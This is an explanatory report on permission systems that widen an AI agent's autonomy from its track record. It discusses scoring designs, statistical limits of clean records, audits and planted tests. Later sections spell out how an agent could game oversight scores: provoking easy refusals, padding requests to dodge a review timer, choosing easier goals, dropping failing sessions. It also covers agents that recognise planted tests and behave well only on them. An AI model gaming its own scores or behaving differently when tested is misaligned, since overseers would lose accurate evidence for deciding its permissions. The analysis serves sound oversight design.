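# When an AI agent's track record sets its permissions: gaming, lock-in and drift

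## How a track record sets an AI agent's permissions

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that uses tools to take actions such as editing files, sending messages, issuing refunds or making payments. Its permissions determine what it may do without asking and how closely people or other software review its actions. Whoever runs the agent usually sets these permissions once, at installation, and changes them by hand if at all. In some newer designs, permissions depend on the agent's conduct instead. The agent starts with few permissions, gains more after a run of good work, and loses them after bad work.

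Such a design keeps a record of the agent's past actions and their outcomes. Software computes a score from the record, and a permission rule turns the score into permissions, often in ranked tiers. A credit limit that rises when the borrower repays on time works in much the same way. In both cases, current permissions affect what happens next and therefore what enters the record, which in turn affects later permissions. This feedback loop raises two worries. Agents, or the developers who tune them, may find ways to raise the score without making the agent more trustworthy. Permissions may also stop responding to the agent's current behavior, or drift from the standard that people first intended.

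### One turn of the loop

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a post by three staff members on the architecture blog of Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a complete design in which agents earn wider permissions through sustained reliability.

Suppose a customer-service agent proposes a tool call to refund an order. Before the call runs, checks inside the agent's process look for six warning signs, including phrases typical of prompt injection (text an attacker plants to hijack the agent), passwords or keys in the call, and tool use that departs from the agent's usual pattern. If the call passes, it goes to a gateway outside the agent, which looks up the agent's current tier and refuses anything the tier's access rules do not expressly permit. The gateway also hides the tools the tier forbids outright, so an agent on the lowest tier sees only two tools.

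If the refund goes through, the system logs the agent's stated reasoning, the tool and inputs it chose, the access rule that applied, the result and the effect on the agent's score. The score runs from 0 to 100 and covers the last 50 actions. Accuracy (completing tasks correctly) counts for 25% of it. Safety (staying within boundaries and permitted tools), consistency (a stable pattern of tool use) and compliance (reasoning before acting, and keeping to guardrails) count for 20% each, and efficiency (avoiding needless retries) counts for 15%. The score places the agent in one of four tiers.

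| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1, Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| T2, Supervised | 41–70 | Write as well; a human approves high-risk actions |
| T3, Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify; the system flags anomalies for review |
| T4, Autonomous | 91–100 | Full access; review only after the fact |

An agent can have a high weighted average and still be unsafe. If it scored 100 on four dimensions and zero on safety, it would average 80, well inside the Trusted tier. AWS therefore also sets a minimum safety score, and an agent that falls below it drops to a lower tier whatever its average, though the post doesn't say what the minimum is. The share of an agent's proposals that operators reject also limits its safety score. If they reject 30%, the score can be at most 70.

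Agents lose permissions faster than they gain them. Every new agent starts at T1, however well it did in testing. To move up a tier, it must keep its score above the promotion threshold for the whole 50-action window. That threshold is five points above the bottom of the next tier, so that an agent near a boundary doesn't keep switching between tiers. A single detected injection immediately demotes an agent.

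An agent's permissions also shape its track record. An agent on T1 can only read and list, so it earns permission to write through 50 good actions that involve no writing. On T2 a human approves the risky actions, so part of the record there shows how the agent behaves under supervision. Each promotion changes both what the agent can do and the evidence for the next decision, and the permission rule has to treat a record built under narrow permissions as a forecast of conduct under wider ones.

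AWS offers no evidence of how good that forecast is. Its post describes a design built from AWS's own products and presents the weights and tier boundaries as a starting template for customers. It reports no trial, error rates or comparison with fixed permissions.

### A score that only recommends

In *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, Sato (2026) gives a rather different answer to the question of who decides. The paper, dated 5 September 2026, is an internet draft, a working document in the series of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Drafts lapse after six months unless their authors renew them. This one is an individual's work in progress and not a standard.

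Sato's score consists of five numbers between 0 and 1, each starting at 0.5. They measure whether the agent's stated confidence matches what happens, whether it asks humans for help at the right moments, whether it finishes its tasks, whether it avoids actions that it later has to reverse, and whether it adapts after a refusal. Human readers also get a weighted average, but Sato forbids any automatic change based on it alone, because an average can hide the systematic overconfidence of an agent that completes all its tasks.

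In this design, software may recommend more authority for an agent only when all five scores pass their thresholds, each rests on at least 20 sessions, none is declining, and no strongly negative event has occurred in the last 30 days. A person then reviews the evidence, signs an approval and issues a new credential. Operators cannot switch off the requirement for human approval. In the draft's worked example, a travel-booking agent does well for 10 sessions but is not recommended for promotion, because 10 sessions are too few. After 30, the software recommends a promotion and a human agrees. The design is at an early stage and the example's figures are illustrative. At least one of them does not follow from the draft's default formula, since one reversal in 47 actions should give a precision score of about 0.57 and the example has 0.90.

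The two designs handle demotion differently. AWS's design demotes an agent at once. Sato's design lets operators automate only reductions at the mildest of three urgency levels and requires human approval for the more urgent ones. An agent that triggers the most serious warning therefore keeps its level of authority until a person responds, although people can still end its session or revoke its credential by other means.

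The requirement of human approval also leaves some promotions automatic. Within a mandate that a human has already granted, access rules can depend directly on the agent's score. In one of Sato's examples, an agent may read health data in a booking once its self-assessment score reaches 0.75 and its judgement score 0.70, without a new human decision. Operators can also let an agent with a good score stop for confirmation less often. Permissions should include how closely someone reviews an agent's actions, so this reduction in review is a promotion too, and the agent receives it automatically.

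### Why use history at all

An operator could also set an agent's permissions without using a track record. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. It defines five levels by the user's role, from "operator" at the lowest to "observer" at the highest. It proposes that an outside body evaluate each agent and certify the highest level at which it may run. The certificate would depend on that evaluation rather than a running record. A new tool or environment could invalidate it, and the developer would then have to apply again.

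The weakness of a permission fixed in advance is that it doesn't reflect what happens afterwards. AWS points out that the same agent can be accurate on Monday and wrong on Tuesday after a change of prompt or model. Sato complains that an agent with 200 good sessions holds the same credential as one that started yesterday.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) make the fullest case for relying on track records. They argue that a verifiable history of past actions predicts an agent's reliability, which nobody can observe directly. They also argue that people who delegate tasks to a trusted agent can spend less on monitoring and checking, and that the system encourages good conduct because an agent with a damaged reputation loses future earnings.

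Some of these reasons are weaker than others. The saving depends on the prediction, because an operator who stops reviewing an agent based on a bad forecast only postpones the cost. The prediction depends on the agent and its tasks staying roughly the same. The reward works only on someone or something that responds to the prospect of future loss. A company that sells an agent's services plainly does, but whether the agent itself does is an empirical question. *Intelligent AI Delegation* bases its framework on human organisations and markets and reports no experiments on this question.

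Tomašev and colleagues would base only some permissions on reputation. An agent with a good reputation could earn standing permissions for routine tasks whose effects people can undo. In healthcare or critical infrastructure, they would grant access only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate. Their reason is the "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker tricks a program with valid credentials into misusing them. Even a spotless record is little protection against this, because the attack comes through the agent's current input. The top tier of the AWS design is permissive by this standard, since it gives agents full access and leaves review until afterwards.

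### How much a good record should count

Any score has to weigh a short clean record against a long and slightly blemished one. A simple and widely used method comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, who designed it for online marketplaces. The method starts from the simplest case, in which every past action was either a success or a failure, and asks how likely the next one is to succeed. Before any evidence, every probability of success between 0 and 1 counts as equally plausible. After *r* successes and *s* failures, the plausible values follow a beta distribution with parameters *r* + 1 and *s* + 1, and the score is the mean of that distribution:

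score = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a newcomer scores 0.5. Buyers are often only partly satisfied, so Jøsang and Ismail also let *r* and *s* take fractional values. For example, a half-satisfactory transaction can add 0.5 to each.

An agent with 8 successes in 8 actions scores 9/10, or 0.900. An agent with 88 successes in 96 actions scores 89/98, or about 0.908, which is slightly higher even though its raw success rate is 92% rather than 100%. The formula discounts thin evidence, which seems reasonable. But the scores don't show how much less certain the first agent's estimate is. The standard deviation of its distribution is about 0.09, against 0.03 for the second agent. One more failure would lower the first agent's score to 0.818 and the second's only to 0.899. A permission rule that uses only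 the score treats the two agents as nearly equal, which is a good argument for also requiring a minimum amount of evidence, as Sato does.

In *SAFEFLOW*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2025) applied the method to AI agents. Their system controls which information an agent may see and act on. It scores the agent on its last 100 operations, counting each as a success or a violation and giving more weight to those that involve sensitive data. An agent becomes eligible for a more trusted level when its score passes a threshold, which they suggest setting at 0.98. With equal weights, an agent with no violations would need 49 operations to pass. Over a full window of 100, an agent with one violation would still pass narrowly (100/102), but a second would put it below the threshold (99/102). After any violation, the agent immediately loses access to information as sensitive as what it mishandled, whatever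 its score.

Li and colleagues tested the wider system on 332 scenarios with deceptive screens and 25 in which several agents compete for shared resources. Those scenarios test coordination and resistance to attack, but not whether agents with a score of 0.98 deserve their promotion. The formula assumes that all of an agent's actions have the same probability of success, which is false if the agent behaves differently when more is at stake.

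### Older systems, where history only restricts

Computer security has used history to control access for decades, mostly to remove permissions rather than grant them. Brewer and Nash introduced the best-known case, the Chinese Wall model, in 1989 to deal with conflicts of interest among consultants. Sandhu's *The Chinese Wall Lattice* illustrates it with two banks and two oil companies. A consultant may start with any of the four. Once she has read one bank's files, she can no longer read the other bank's, but both oil companies remain open to her until she chooses one. However discreetly she handles the first bank's files, she does not regain access to the second's.

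Programs can work under similar constraints. Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary, in *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code*, kept a selective history of each program's access requests in order to tell safe requests from dangerous ones. Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, worked out a more general scheme for software that mixes trusted and untrusted code. Each piece of code has a fixed set of static rights, which depend mainly on where it came from. The running program has a set of current rights. Whenever a piece of code runs, the system updates them:

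new current rights = old current rights ∩ static rights of the code that runs

The symbol ∩ means that only rights in both sets remain. Suppose a trusted library calls an untrusted routine that has no right to delete files, and after the routine finishes, the library tries to delete a file itself. The attempt fails because the routine might have changed which file the library is about to delete. The library can ask for the lost right back, but this restores at most the static rights it started with. By default, as Banerjee and Naumann put it, permissions after execution are at most the permissions before it.

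In these systems, good conduct cannot raise a program's permissions above a limit that someone fixed in advance, so a program has nothing to gain from building up a good record. A track-record design deliberately gives up that property by letting evidence raise the limit, which gives anyone who can influence the evidence a reason to do so. Some of the older logic remains. In the AWS design, when one agent delegates work to another, the action runs at the lowest tier of any agent in the chain, which amounts to intersecting the agents' rights.

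### What adapts: the agent and the permission rule

An agent's permissions are *g*(*f*(*R*)), where *R* is its track record, *f* is the formula that computes a score from the record, and *g* is the rule that sets permissions from the score. The agent's next action depends on those permissions and on the agent itself, and the outcome becomes part of *R*. Permissions change even if the agent, the formula and the rule stay fixed, because *R* grows and each new permission tier brings new kinds of task. In practice, the agent and the rule soon change too.

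An agent can change through training, if developers use scores or logged outcomes to adjust the underlying model. It can also change through memory, if it stores notes about which actions led to a refusal or a demotion and reads them before it acts again. How much of this happens in deployed systems is unclear. Tomašev and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that long-term memory remained an open research problem and that current language models did not readily support continual learning. This suggests that agents change more from one version to the next than from one action to the next.

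Selection by developers doesn't require the agent to learn. In the AWS design, this selection happens at a delivery gate. Every change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tools triggers a round of tests, including attempts at prompt injection and data theft, and a single unauthorised tool call in those adversarial cases blocks the release. A version that passes becomes the stable version, which the system restores if safety in production falls below the floor. Over many rounds, the surviving versions are the ones that do well on the tests and the score. This can happen even if no one intends to produce an agent that is good at scoring well and the agent has no information about the score.

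The permission rule changes when someone refits it to new data, for instance because agents promoted at 76 points cause too many incidents, or when someone moves a threshold by hand. The AWS design makes this easy because the scoring model and tier boundaries are configuration settings rather than code. Operators can also change the weights behind the score, which has much the same effect on who gets promoted. Sato makes the weights adjustable too, but requires the system to store them with the score so that an auditor can trace which weights produced a recommendation. The system makes no such record when the human part of the rule changes, for example when users who once read each request start approving requests automatically.

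## What the record leaves out

A track record can mislead even if the agent's behavior and the permission rule stay the same. A short clean record is compatible with a wide range of failure rates. Permissions also determine which actions the agent takes at all, and which of those people examine closely.

### How much a clean run proves

Take an agent that has completed *n* actions without a failure. Assume that every action has the same probability *p* of failing and that failures are independent of each other. The chance of a clean run is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find out how bad the agent could be, look for the value of *p* at which a clean run becomes implausible. By convention, statisticians draw that line at 5%:

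(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent has completed *n* actions without a failure, the rule of three gives 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on its failure rate. After 50 clean actions the bound is 6%, and after 200 it is 1.5%. An agent with 50 clean actions may well fail far less than 6% of the time. But an agent with a 6% failure rate would still complete 50 actions without a failure about one time in 20, so the record can't comfortably rule out that rate.

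This makes the thresholds in existing designs look less demanding. An agent with no recorded violations passes the 0.98 threshold that Li and colleagues suggest after 49 operations, when its violation rate could still be as high as about 6%. Sato's minimum is 20 sessions, and if all 20 went well, the rate could still be as high as about 14%.

Luck matters more when many agents are candidates for promotion. Of 100 agents that each fail 6% of the time, four or five will have a clean record after their first 50 actions. An agent can also qualify by luck over time if the rule accepts any 50 clean actions in a row, not just the first 50. Under that rule, an agent with a 6% failure rate will qualify after about 350 actions on average.

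A clean record of 50 actions is almost no help in judging the risk of rare disasters. An agent that wipes a customer database once in 10,000 actions has a 99.5% chance of getting through 50 actions cleanly. For an agent that does it once in a million actions, the chance is 99.995%. The clean record therefore gives an operator almost no reason to think it has the safer agent, even though the other is 100 times as likely to wipe a database. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean actions.

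Those actions would also have to be independent and of the right kind. Fifty refunds that follow the same template are not 50 separate trials, because an agent that handles the template correctly once will probably do so again. If they amount to five different situations, the bound is about 45%. If the agent has never taken a kind of action, such as writing a file while on the lowest AWS tier, *n* is zero and there is no bound, so any confidence about such actions has to come from something other than this agent's record.

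Higher stakes make the same uncertainty more expensive. If an agent can lose at most $50 on an action, a 6% failure rate costs at most $3 per action on average, but that maximum rises to $3,000 if promotion increases the possible loss to $50,000.

### Waymo and the freeways

Driverless cars have a much longer record than any agent in these designs. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It says its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, or 0.67 per million miles against 3.77. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, which works out to about 3 instead of about 58. These differences are too large to be plausibly explained by luck.

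On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. In a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson said the company's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones. In early November three cars had driven into a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another had apparently tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic.

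The crash figures and the ban are compatible because they concern different roads and different events. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where the company says it has driven only limited miles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Because the 82% figure counts only crashes, it would be the same even if all eleven incidents had happened during the period Waymo analyzed.

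Even after 271 million miles, Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw statistically significant conclusions about fatal crashes alone. If its cars had been in no fatal crashes over that distance, the rule of three would still put the upper bound on the rate at about one per 90 million miles.

The California DMV was deciding whether Waymo's cars can handle freeway construction zones, and their record there was short and poor. Waymo's excellent overall safety record and the lack of injuries in these incidents would be good grounds for objecting if the DMV had been deciding whether the cars are safer than human drivers overall. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo began freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025, paused freeway rides nationwide in May 2026 to address how its cars responded to construction zones, and resumed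 them in late July after software updates. The DMV said the latest incidents occurred despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May failures.

The ban stays until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV has given no timeline for its review. Waymo has stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. At the end of November, its recall of 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet, had no remedy for the closed-lane problem except keeping the cars off freeways.

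The restriction is also narrow. Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, and it still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can gather new evidence under supervision. An operator of software agents could make its restrictions similarly narrow by keeping a separate score for each kind of action, but each score would then have a smaller *n*. If 200 clean actions are spread evenly over ten kinds, each kind has only 20, and the upper bound on its failure rate is about 14% instead of 1.5%.

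### Promotion can make an agent look better

In the cases so far, the record has been accurate, though short or about the wrong thing. The record also depends on the detection rate, which is the share of violations that get recorded. Agents with wider permissions usually get less review, as they do on the upper tiers of the AWS design.

An agent might commit a violation in 5% of its actions, both before and after promotion. Before promotion, human reviewers check each action in advance and catch and block 90% of the violations. After promotion, a later audit catches 20%. These rates are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any fall in detection.

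| Per 1,000 actions | Under review | After promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Violations attempted | 50 | 50 |
| Violations recorded | 45 | 10 |
| Recorded violation rate | 4.5% | 1% |
| Violations that take effect | 5 | 50 |

The recorded violation rate falls by more than three quarters even though the agent hasn't changed. Anyone who compares the two periods will conclude that the promotion was a success, when in fact ten times as many violations now take effect. The agent could also get much worse unnoticed, because its true violation rate would have to reach 22.5% before the recorded rate returned to the 4.5% it had under review.

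A demotion misleads in the opposite direction, because closer review would raise the recorded rate from 1% to 4.5%. The demotion would then look well justified even if the operator had ordered it by mistake.

Some of the signals in a score may disappear. In the AWS design, operators' rejections limit an agent's safety score. Once operators stop approving actions in advance, they have nothing to reject, so the limit no longer applies, whether or not the agent has become safer.

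None of the designs discussed so far comes with measurements of how steeply detection falls in practice. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes such a fall in a simulated marketplace and offsets it with a complaint-based penalty that grows with the seller's reputation.

### Actions that never happened

Close review also leaves gaps in the record, because when a reviewer refuses an action, nobody finds out what it would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because earlier decisions select which cases ever receive a label such as "harmful" or "harmless". Bail is a standard example, since a court can observe whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases the defendant. Lenders face the same difficulty with applicants they turn down, and they use the term "reject inference" for estimating how those applicants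 would have repaid.

Suppose an agent asks 100 times to delete a customer's account. A reviewer approves 60 of the requests, and two of those deletions are mistakes. The failure rate among approved requests is 3.3%. Across all 100 requests, the number of mistakes could be from 2, if every refused deletion would have been fine, to 42, if every one would have been a mistake. More data of the same kind will not narrow that range much, because the uncertainty comes from the 40 refused requests, which have no outcome.

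The simplest form of reject inference fits a statistical model to the approved cases and applies it to the refused ones. This works if approved and refused requests that look alike in the record are equally risky. Often they aren't, because the reviewer knew something the system didn't log. If she refused a deletion because the customer had just phoned to complain, the model will treat it like any other deletion and probably underestimate the risk.

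Differences between reviewers can help estimate how often refused requests would have gone wrong. Suppose the system assigns requests at random to two reviewers. The stricter one approves 60 out of 100, of which 2 go wrong, and the more lenient one approves 80 out of 100, of which 6 go wrong. If the lenient reviewer approves everything the stricter one would, her 20 extra approvals account for 4 extra mistakes. Those requests therefore fail about 20% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the ones the stricter reviewer approves. The comparison needs many more cases to be reliable, and it gives no information about the 20 requests that both reviewers would refuse.

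An operator could also collect the missing information by approving a random few of the actions it would normally refuse, provided that they would do little harm and are easy to undo. A lender can do the same by making a few small loans to randomly chosen applicants below its usual cut-off and treating the losses as the cost of learning. Approving a large payment or a permanent deletion this way would be reckless, but the operator could rehearse such actions on a copy of the system, which helps to the extent that the copy behaves like the original.

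Mistaken approvals are therefore easier to detect than mistaken refusals. A bad approval tends to produce a bad outcome that someone may notice, whereas a bad refusal produces no outcome that could show the reviewer was wrong. Where refusals also count against the agent, as they do in the AWS design, an overcautious reviewer can hold down a good agent's score indefinitely, and a new agent whose requests are all refused cannot build a record.

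### Random audits

The most direct remedy for falling detection is to examine a random sample of every agent's actions, with the same care and at the same rate on every tier. Trusted agents would still be exempt from most of the review that new agents get, but not from this sampling.

Suppose the operator audits 10% of actions, chosen at random, and examines each one as closely as the reviewers did before promotion, so that it again catches 90% of violations. Over 2,000 actions, the agent with a 5% violation rate commits 100 violations. The audit covers 200 actions, which contain about 10 violations, and catches 9. Dividing by the audit probability gives the estimate for all 2,000 actions:

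9 / 0.10 = 90 violations, or 4.5%

This matches the recorded rate under full review, so the apparent improvement disappears. The operator can make this comparison without knowing that auditors miss one violation in ten, as long as they miss the same share on every tier. If it does know, it can divide again by 0.9 to get the true figure of 100.

Dividing by the audit rate also works when the rate is lower, but the estimate becomes much noisier. At 1%, the operator would audit only 20 of the 2,000 actions. About 40% of the time, it would find no violations and conclude that the agent had committed none. If it found one, that violation would count as 100 and put the estimate at 5%. Even with 200 audits, finding 9 violations is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 8%. If the audit rate fell as trust grew, the operator would have the least information about the agents that can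 do the most damage.

Auditing at a constant rate takes a lot of reviewers' time, though. At a 10% rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need 100 audits a day. At five minutes each, those audits would fill one person's working day and reduce the savings on monitoring that Tomašev and colleagues expect from trusted agents. A 1% rate would need only ten audits a day, but collecting 200 would take 20 days, and by then the agent may be running on a different model.

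Operators can save some effort by auditing dangerous actions more often than harmless ones, as long as they fix the audit rates beforehand and divide the number of violations found for each type of action by that type's rate. If they audit 50% of payments and 5% of file reads, two bad payments count as 4 and one bad read counts as 20, so one chance finding among the rarely audited actions can dominate the total. Violations discovered through complaints or alarms belong in the record but not in this calculation, because nobody knows how likely they were to be discovered.

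The rule of three applies again when audits are used to check for rare disasters, but *n* is now the number of audited actions. Even if an agent has taken a million actions, 200 clean audits only bound its disaster rate at 1.5%, or slightly more if auditors miss things. An operator worried about a one-in-10,000 catastrophe would need 30,000 clean audits, and is probably better off requiring approval for the actions that could cause one.

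### Planted test cases

Dividing by the audit probability corrects for actions that nobody examined, but not for violations that auditors examined and missed. To estimate how many they missed, someone has to know the right answers in advance.

To estimate how many cases of cheating a software monitor missed, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran the monitor on examples its staff had identified by hand. The staff still treat the resulting counts of cheating as lower bounds. An operator can test its auditors the same way by slipping known violations into their queue. If they catch 40 out of 50, their detection rate is about 80%, though with so few cases it could plausibly be from 66% to 90%. The estimate will also be too high if the planted violations are more obvious than real ones.

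Planted cases can test the agent as well. AWS's design mixes synthetic requests whose correct responses are known into a small share of live traffic. Software checks whether the agent calls the expected tools in the expected order and avoids forbidden ones. AWS keeps the results out of its production metrics. The main advantage of such tests is that they can cover rare situations. An operator can present 1,000 fraudulent payment requests to an agent in a week without risking any money, whereas ordinary traffic might contain one a year. But passing these tests is evidence only about the kinds of fraud the designers thought of.

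More seriously, the agent may recognize the tests and behave well only on them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns, based on testing before release, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Operators can make planted cases harder to spot by building them from real past requests, with the same formatting, timing and irrelevant detail, but they can't be sure this is enough.

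Random audits of ordinary actions offer a check on planted cases. Suppose an agent commits no violations in 200 planted cases, but auditors find 9 in 200 ordinary actions. A gap that large would be very unlikely if both groups had the same rate of detectable violations. Either the planted cases are too easy or the agent can recognize them, and either way the operator should stop relying on them.

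Audits are also harder for an agent to anticipate, because the operator can choose which actions to audit after the agent has taken them. The agent could still infer from its permissions or instructions that people now review its work less often, and change its behavior in all its work, but the audit would detect that change at the usual rate. A late audit finds harm instead of preventing it, which is acceptable for a mistaken refund but much less so for a deleted database.

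## Raising the score without becoming more trustworthy

Random audits show how an agent's actions turned out. They don't stop the agent from choosing its actions to suit the score.

A customer-service agent's accuracy score might rise from 80 to 90 for several reasons. The agent may have started checking each order before issuing a refund, which is real improvement. Or it may have started passing complicated refunds to colleagues, so that only easy ones enter its record. This is gaming, which means raising the score through allowed actions that do not make the agent more trustworthy. Editing the log would be tampering, because it changes the record instead of the agent's behavior. If the agent checks orders carefully only until it wins a promotion, the score correctly describes its past conduct but poorly predicts its conduct after the promotion.

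*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) similarly describes gaming as the use of methods that, "while not dishonest or against the rules", give an unintended advantage. Its example is the number of books in a family's home, which predicts how well the children do at school. If schools used this number in admissions, parents could fill the attic with unread books and still report an accurate count.

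Gaming doesn't require intent, because developers who keep whichever version scores best can select for it without knowing.

### A model of gaming

Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game with two players. The "Jury" publishes a rule *f* that accepts or rejects. The "Contestant" knows the rule, starts with features *x* and can change them to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). It chooses the *y* that maximizes

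*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

Acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as −1, so the Contestant gains 2 by moving from rejection to acceptance, and it changes its features only if it can do so for less than 2. The Jury tries to give as many contestants as possible the label that is correct for their *original* features. The model therefore assumes that changing features never changes what the contestant is really like.

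A small example shows why the choice of features matters. Suppose an operator scores refund agents from 0 to 10 on each of two features, how thoroughly they check the order and how detailed their written explanations are. Thorough checking causes correct refunds, while detailed explanations only predict them, because careful agents have tended to write more. An agent whose two scores add up to 12 earns a promotion worth 10 to its developer. Each extra point of checking costs the developer 3 in computing time, and each extra point of explanation costs 0.5.

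An agent that starts with 4 on each feature needs four more points.

| Response | Cost | Net benefit | Checking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Four more points of checking | 12 | −2 | 8 |
| Four more points of explanation | 2 | 8 | 4 |

The best response is to write longer explanations. The agent wins its promotion and makes as many bad refunds as before.

Now suppose the operator ignores explanations and promotes any agent that scores at least 6 for checking. The same agent needs two more points, which cost 6, so the developer pays for a real improvement. Raising an agent from 2 to 6 would cost 12, so its developer leaves it at 2.

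Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assumed that removing a link hurts a spammer ten times as much as changing the number of words, because the message loses its purpose without the link. Their method, which takes such harm into account, beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimates of the harm were partly wrong. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reproduced this setting. A rule that ignored gaming was 81% accurate when nobody responded to it, but only about 54% accurate once the people posting reviews did, compared with 50% for guessing. Those responses were calculated to be optimal, so real spammers would probably do less damage, at least at first.

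An operator usually can't compute the best rule. Hardt and colleagues proved that for general costs even an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard to find, so no known method finds one efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds a hardness result for rules that are only locally optimal, meaning no small change would improve them.

### Which scores reward real effort

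In the refund example, the operator could see how thoroughly the agent checked each order. A real log shows only that the agent opened the order record, which it may have then ignored. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models this difficulty. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions, and the evaluator sees only the features those actions produce. Unlike the model of Hardt and colleagues, this one allows some of the effort to be worthwhile.

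In their example, a student's grade depends on a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of looking up answers adds 3 points to the homework alone. If the teacher weights the two equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or looking up answers adds only 1.5, so a student who cares only about the grade will study. If the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points and studying still adds 2, so the student will cheat.

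Sometimes no weights work. If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each piece of work, the student could get the same result from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of looking up answers, with 20 minutes to spare. Whatever the weights, studying would be a waste of time. In general, the teacher can get the student to spend all their effort on studying only if

(studying's effect on test ÷ cheating's effect on test) + (studying's effect on homework ÷ copying's effect on homework) ≥ 1

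In the original example the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or about 1.33. In the second it is 1/3 + 1/3, or about 0.67.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that a more complicated formula doesn't help. If any rule that rewards better features can induce a particular mix of effort, some weighted sum of those features can too. The AWS score is already a weighted sum of five dimensions. An operator can fix wrong weights, but if a trick takes less effort than good work on all five dimensions, the operator needs different measurements.

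The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows how effort turns into features and that the agent always tries to raise its score. Permission tiers create a somewhat different incentive, because extra points within a tier bring no extra permissions. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies agents that put in enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability, and allows for agents that don't fully understand the rule. Such an agent may improve up to the threshold and then stop.

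### Sato's five scores

Sato argues that an agent can improve its scores only through its actual behavior, because software computes them from signed log entries that the agent can't edit. This protects against tampering, but an agent can game its scores without falsifying any entries, and the draft's scoring tables give it many ways to do so. The strategies below are inferences from those tables, not observed behavior.

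*Adaptability* is the share of refused requests that the agent follows with a successful retry in the same session. Suppose an agent has recovered from 5 of 10 genuine refusals, or 50%. It then submits 40 requests with an obvious defect, uses the explanation in each refusal to fix the defect, and retries successfully. It has now recovered from 45 of 50 refusals, or 90%, but is no better at recovering from genuine ones.

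These provoked refusals need not lower the agent's score on *Self-Assessment*, which compares its stated confidence with whether the access rules permit its action. A refusal counts against the agent only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.60. If it states 0.50 for the defective request and 0.90 for the corrected one, the refusal is neutral and the retry is strongly positive. The agent can therefore provoke refusals to raise its Adaptability score without lowering its Self-Assessment score. The draft's security section says that agents gain nothing by stating low confidence when they expect a refusal, because the signal is neutral, but this is true only of Self-Assessment.

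A more basic weakness of Self-Assessment is that a permitted action can still be wrong. An agent that confidently refunds the wrong customer gets a strongly positive signal if the refund is within its limits. AWS instead compares the agent's stated confidence with its past accuracy, and penalizes overconfident failures at twice the normal rate.

*Judgment* rewards an agent for asking for help at the right moments. Human approval is a positive signal, and a human decision to terminate is a strongly positive one. An agent could therefore ask about decisions that look important but that it expects people to approve. To discourage trivial requests, the security section describes a small penalty for those a person approves within 30 seconds, the default threshold. But an agent can avoid this penalty by making a routine request too long to read in 30 seconds.

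The Judgment score may also discourage requests that people would want. An agent that urgently needs a human decision gets a strongly negative signal if nobody responds in time. But an agent that never declares uncertainty is not penalized for failing to ask, because the score detects missed requests only from the agent's own declarations.

*Effectiveness* is the share of sessions in which the agent achieves its declared goal. If the agent can influence the goal, it can declare "reply to the complaint" rather than "resolve the complaint". Sessions with at least ten iterations count for more, but an agent can reach ten by taking smaller steps. It can also close a session that is going badly, which counts as neutral in the scoring table.

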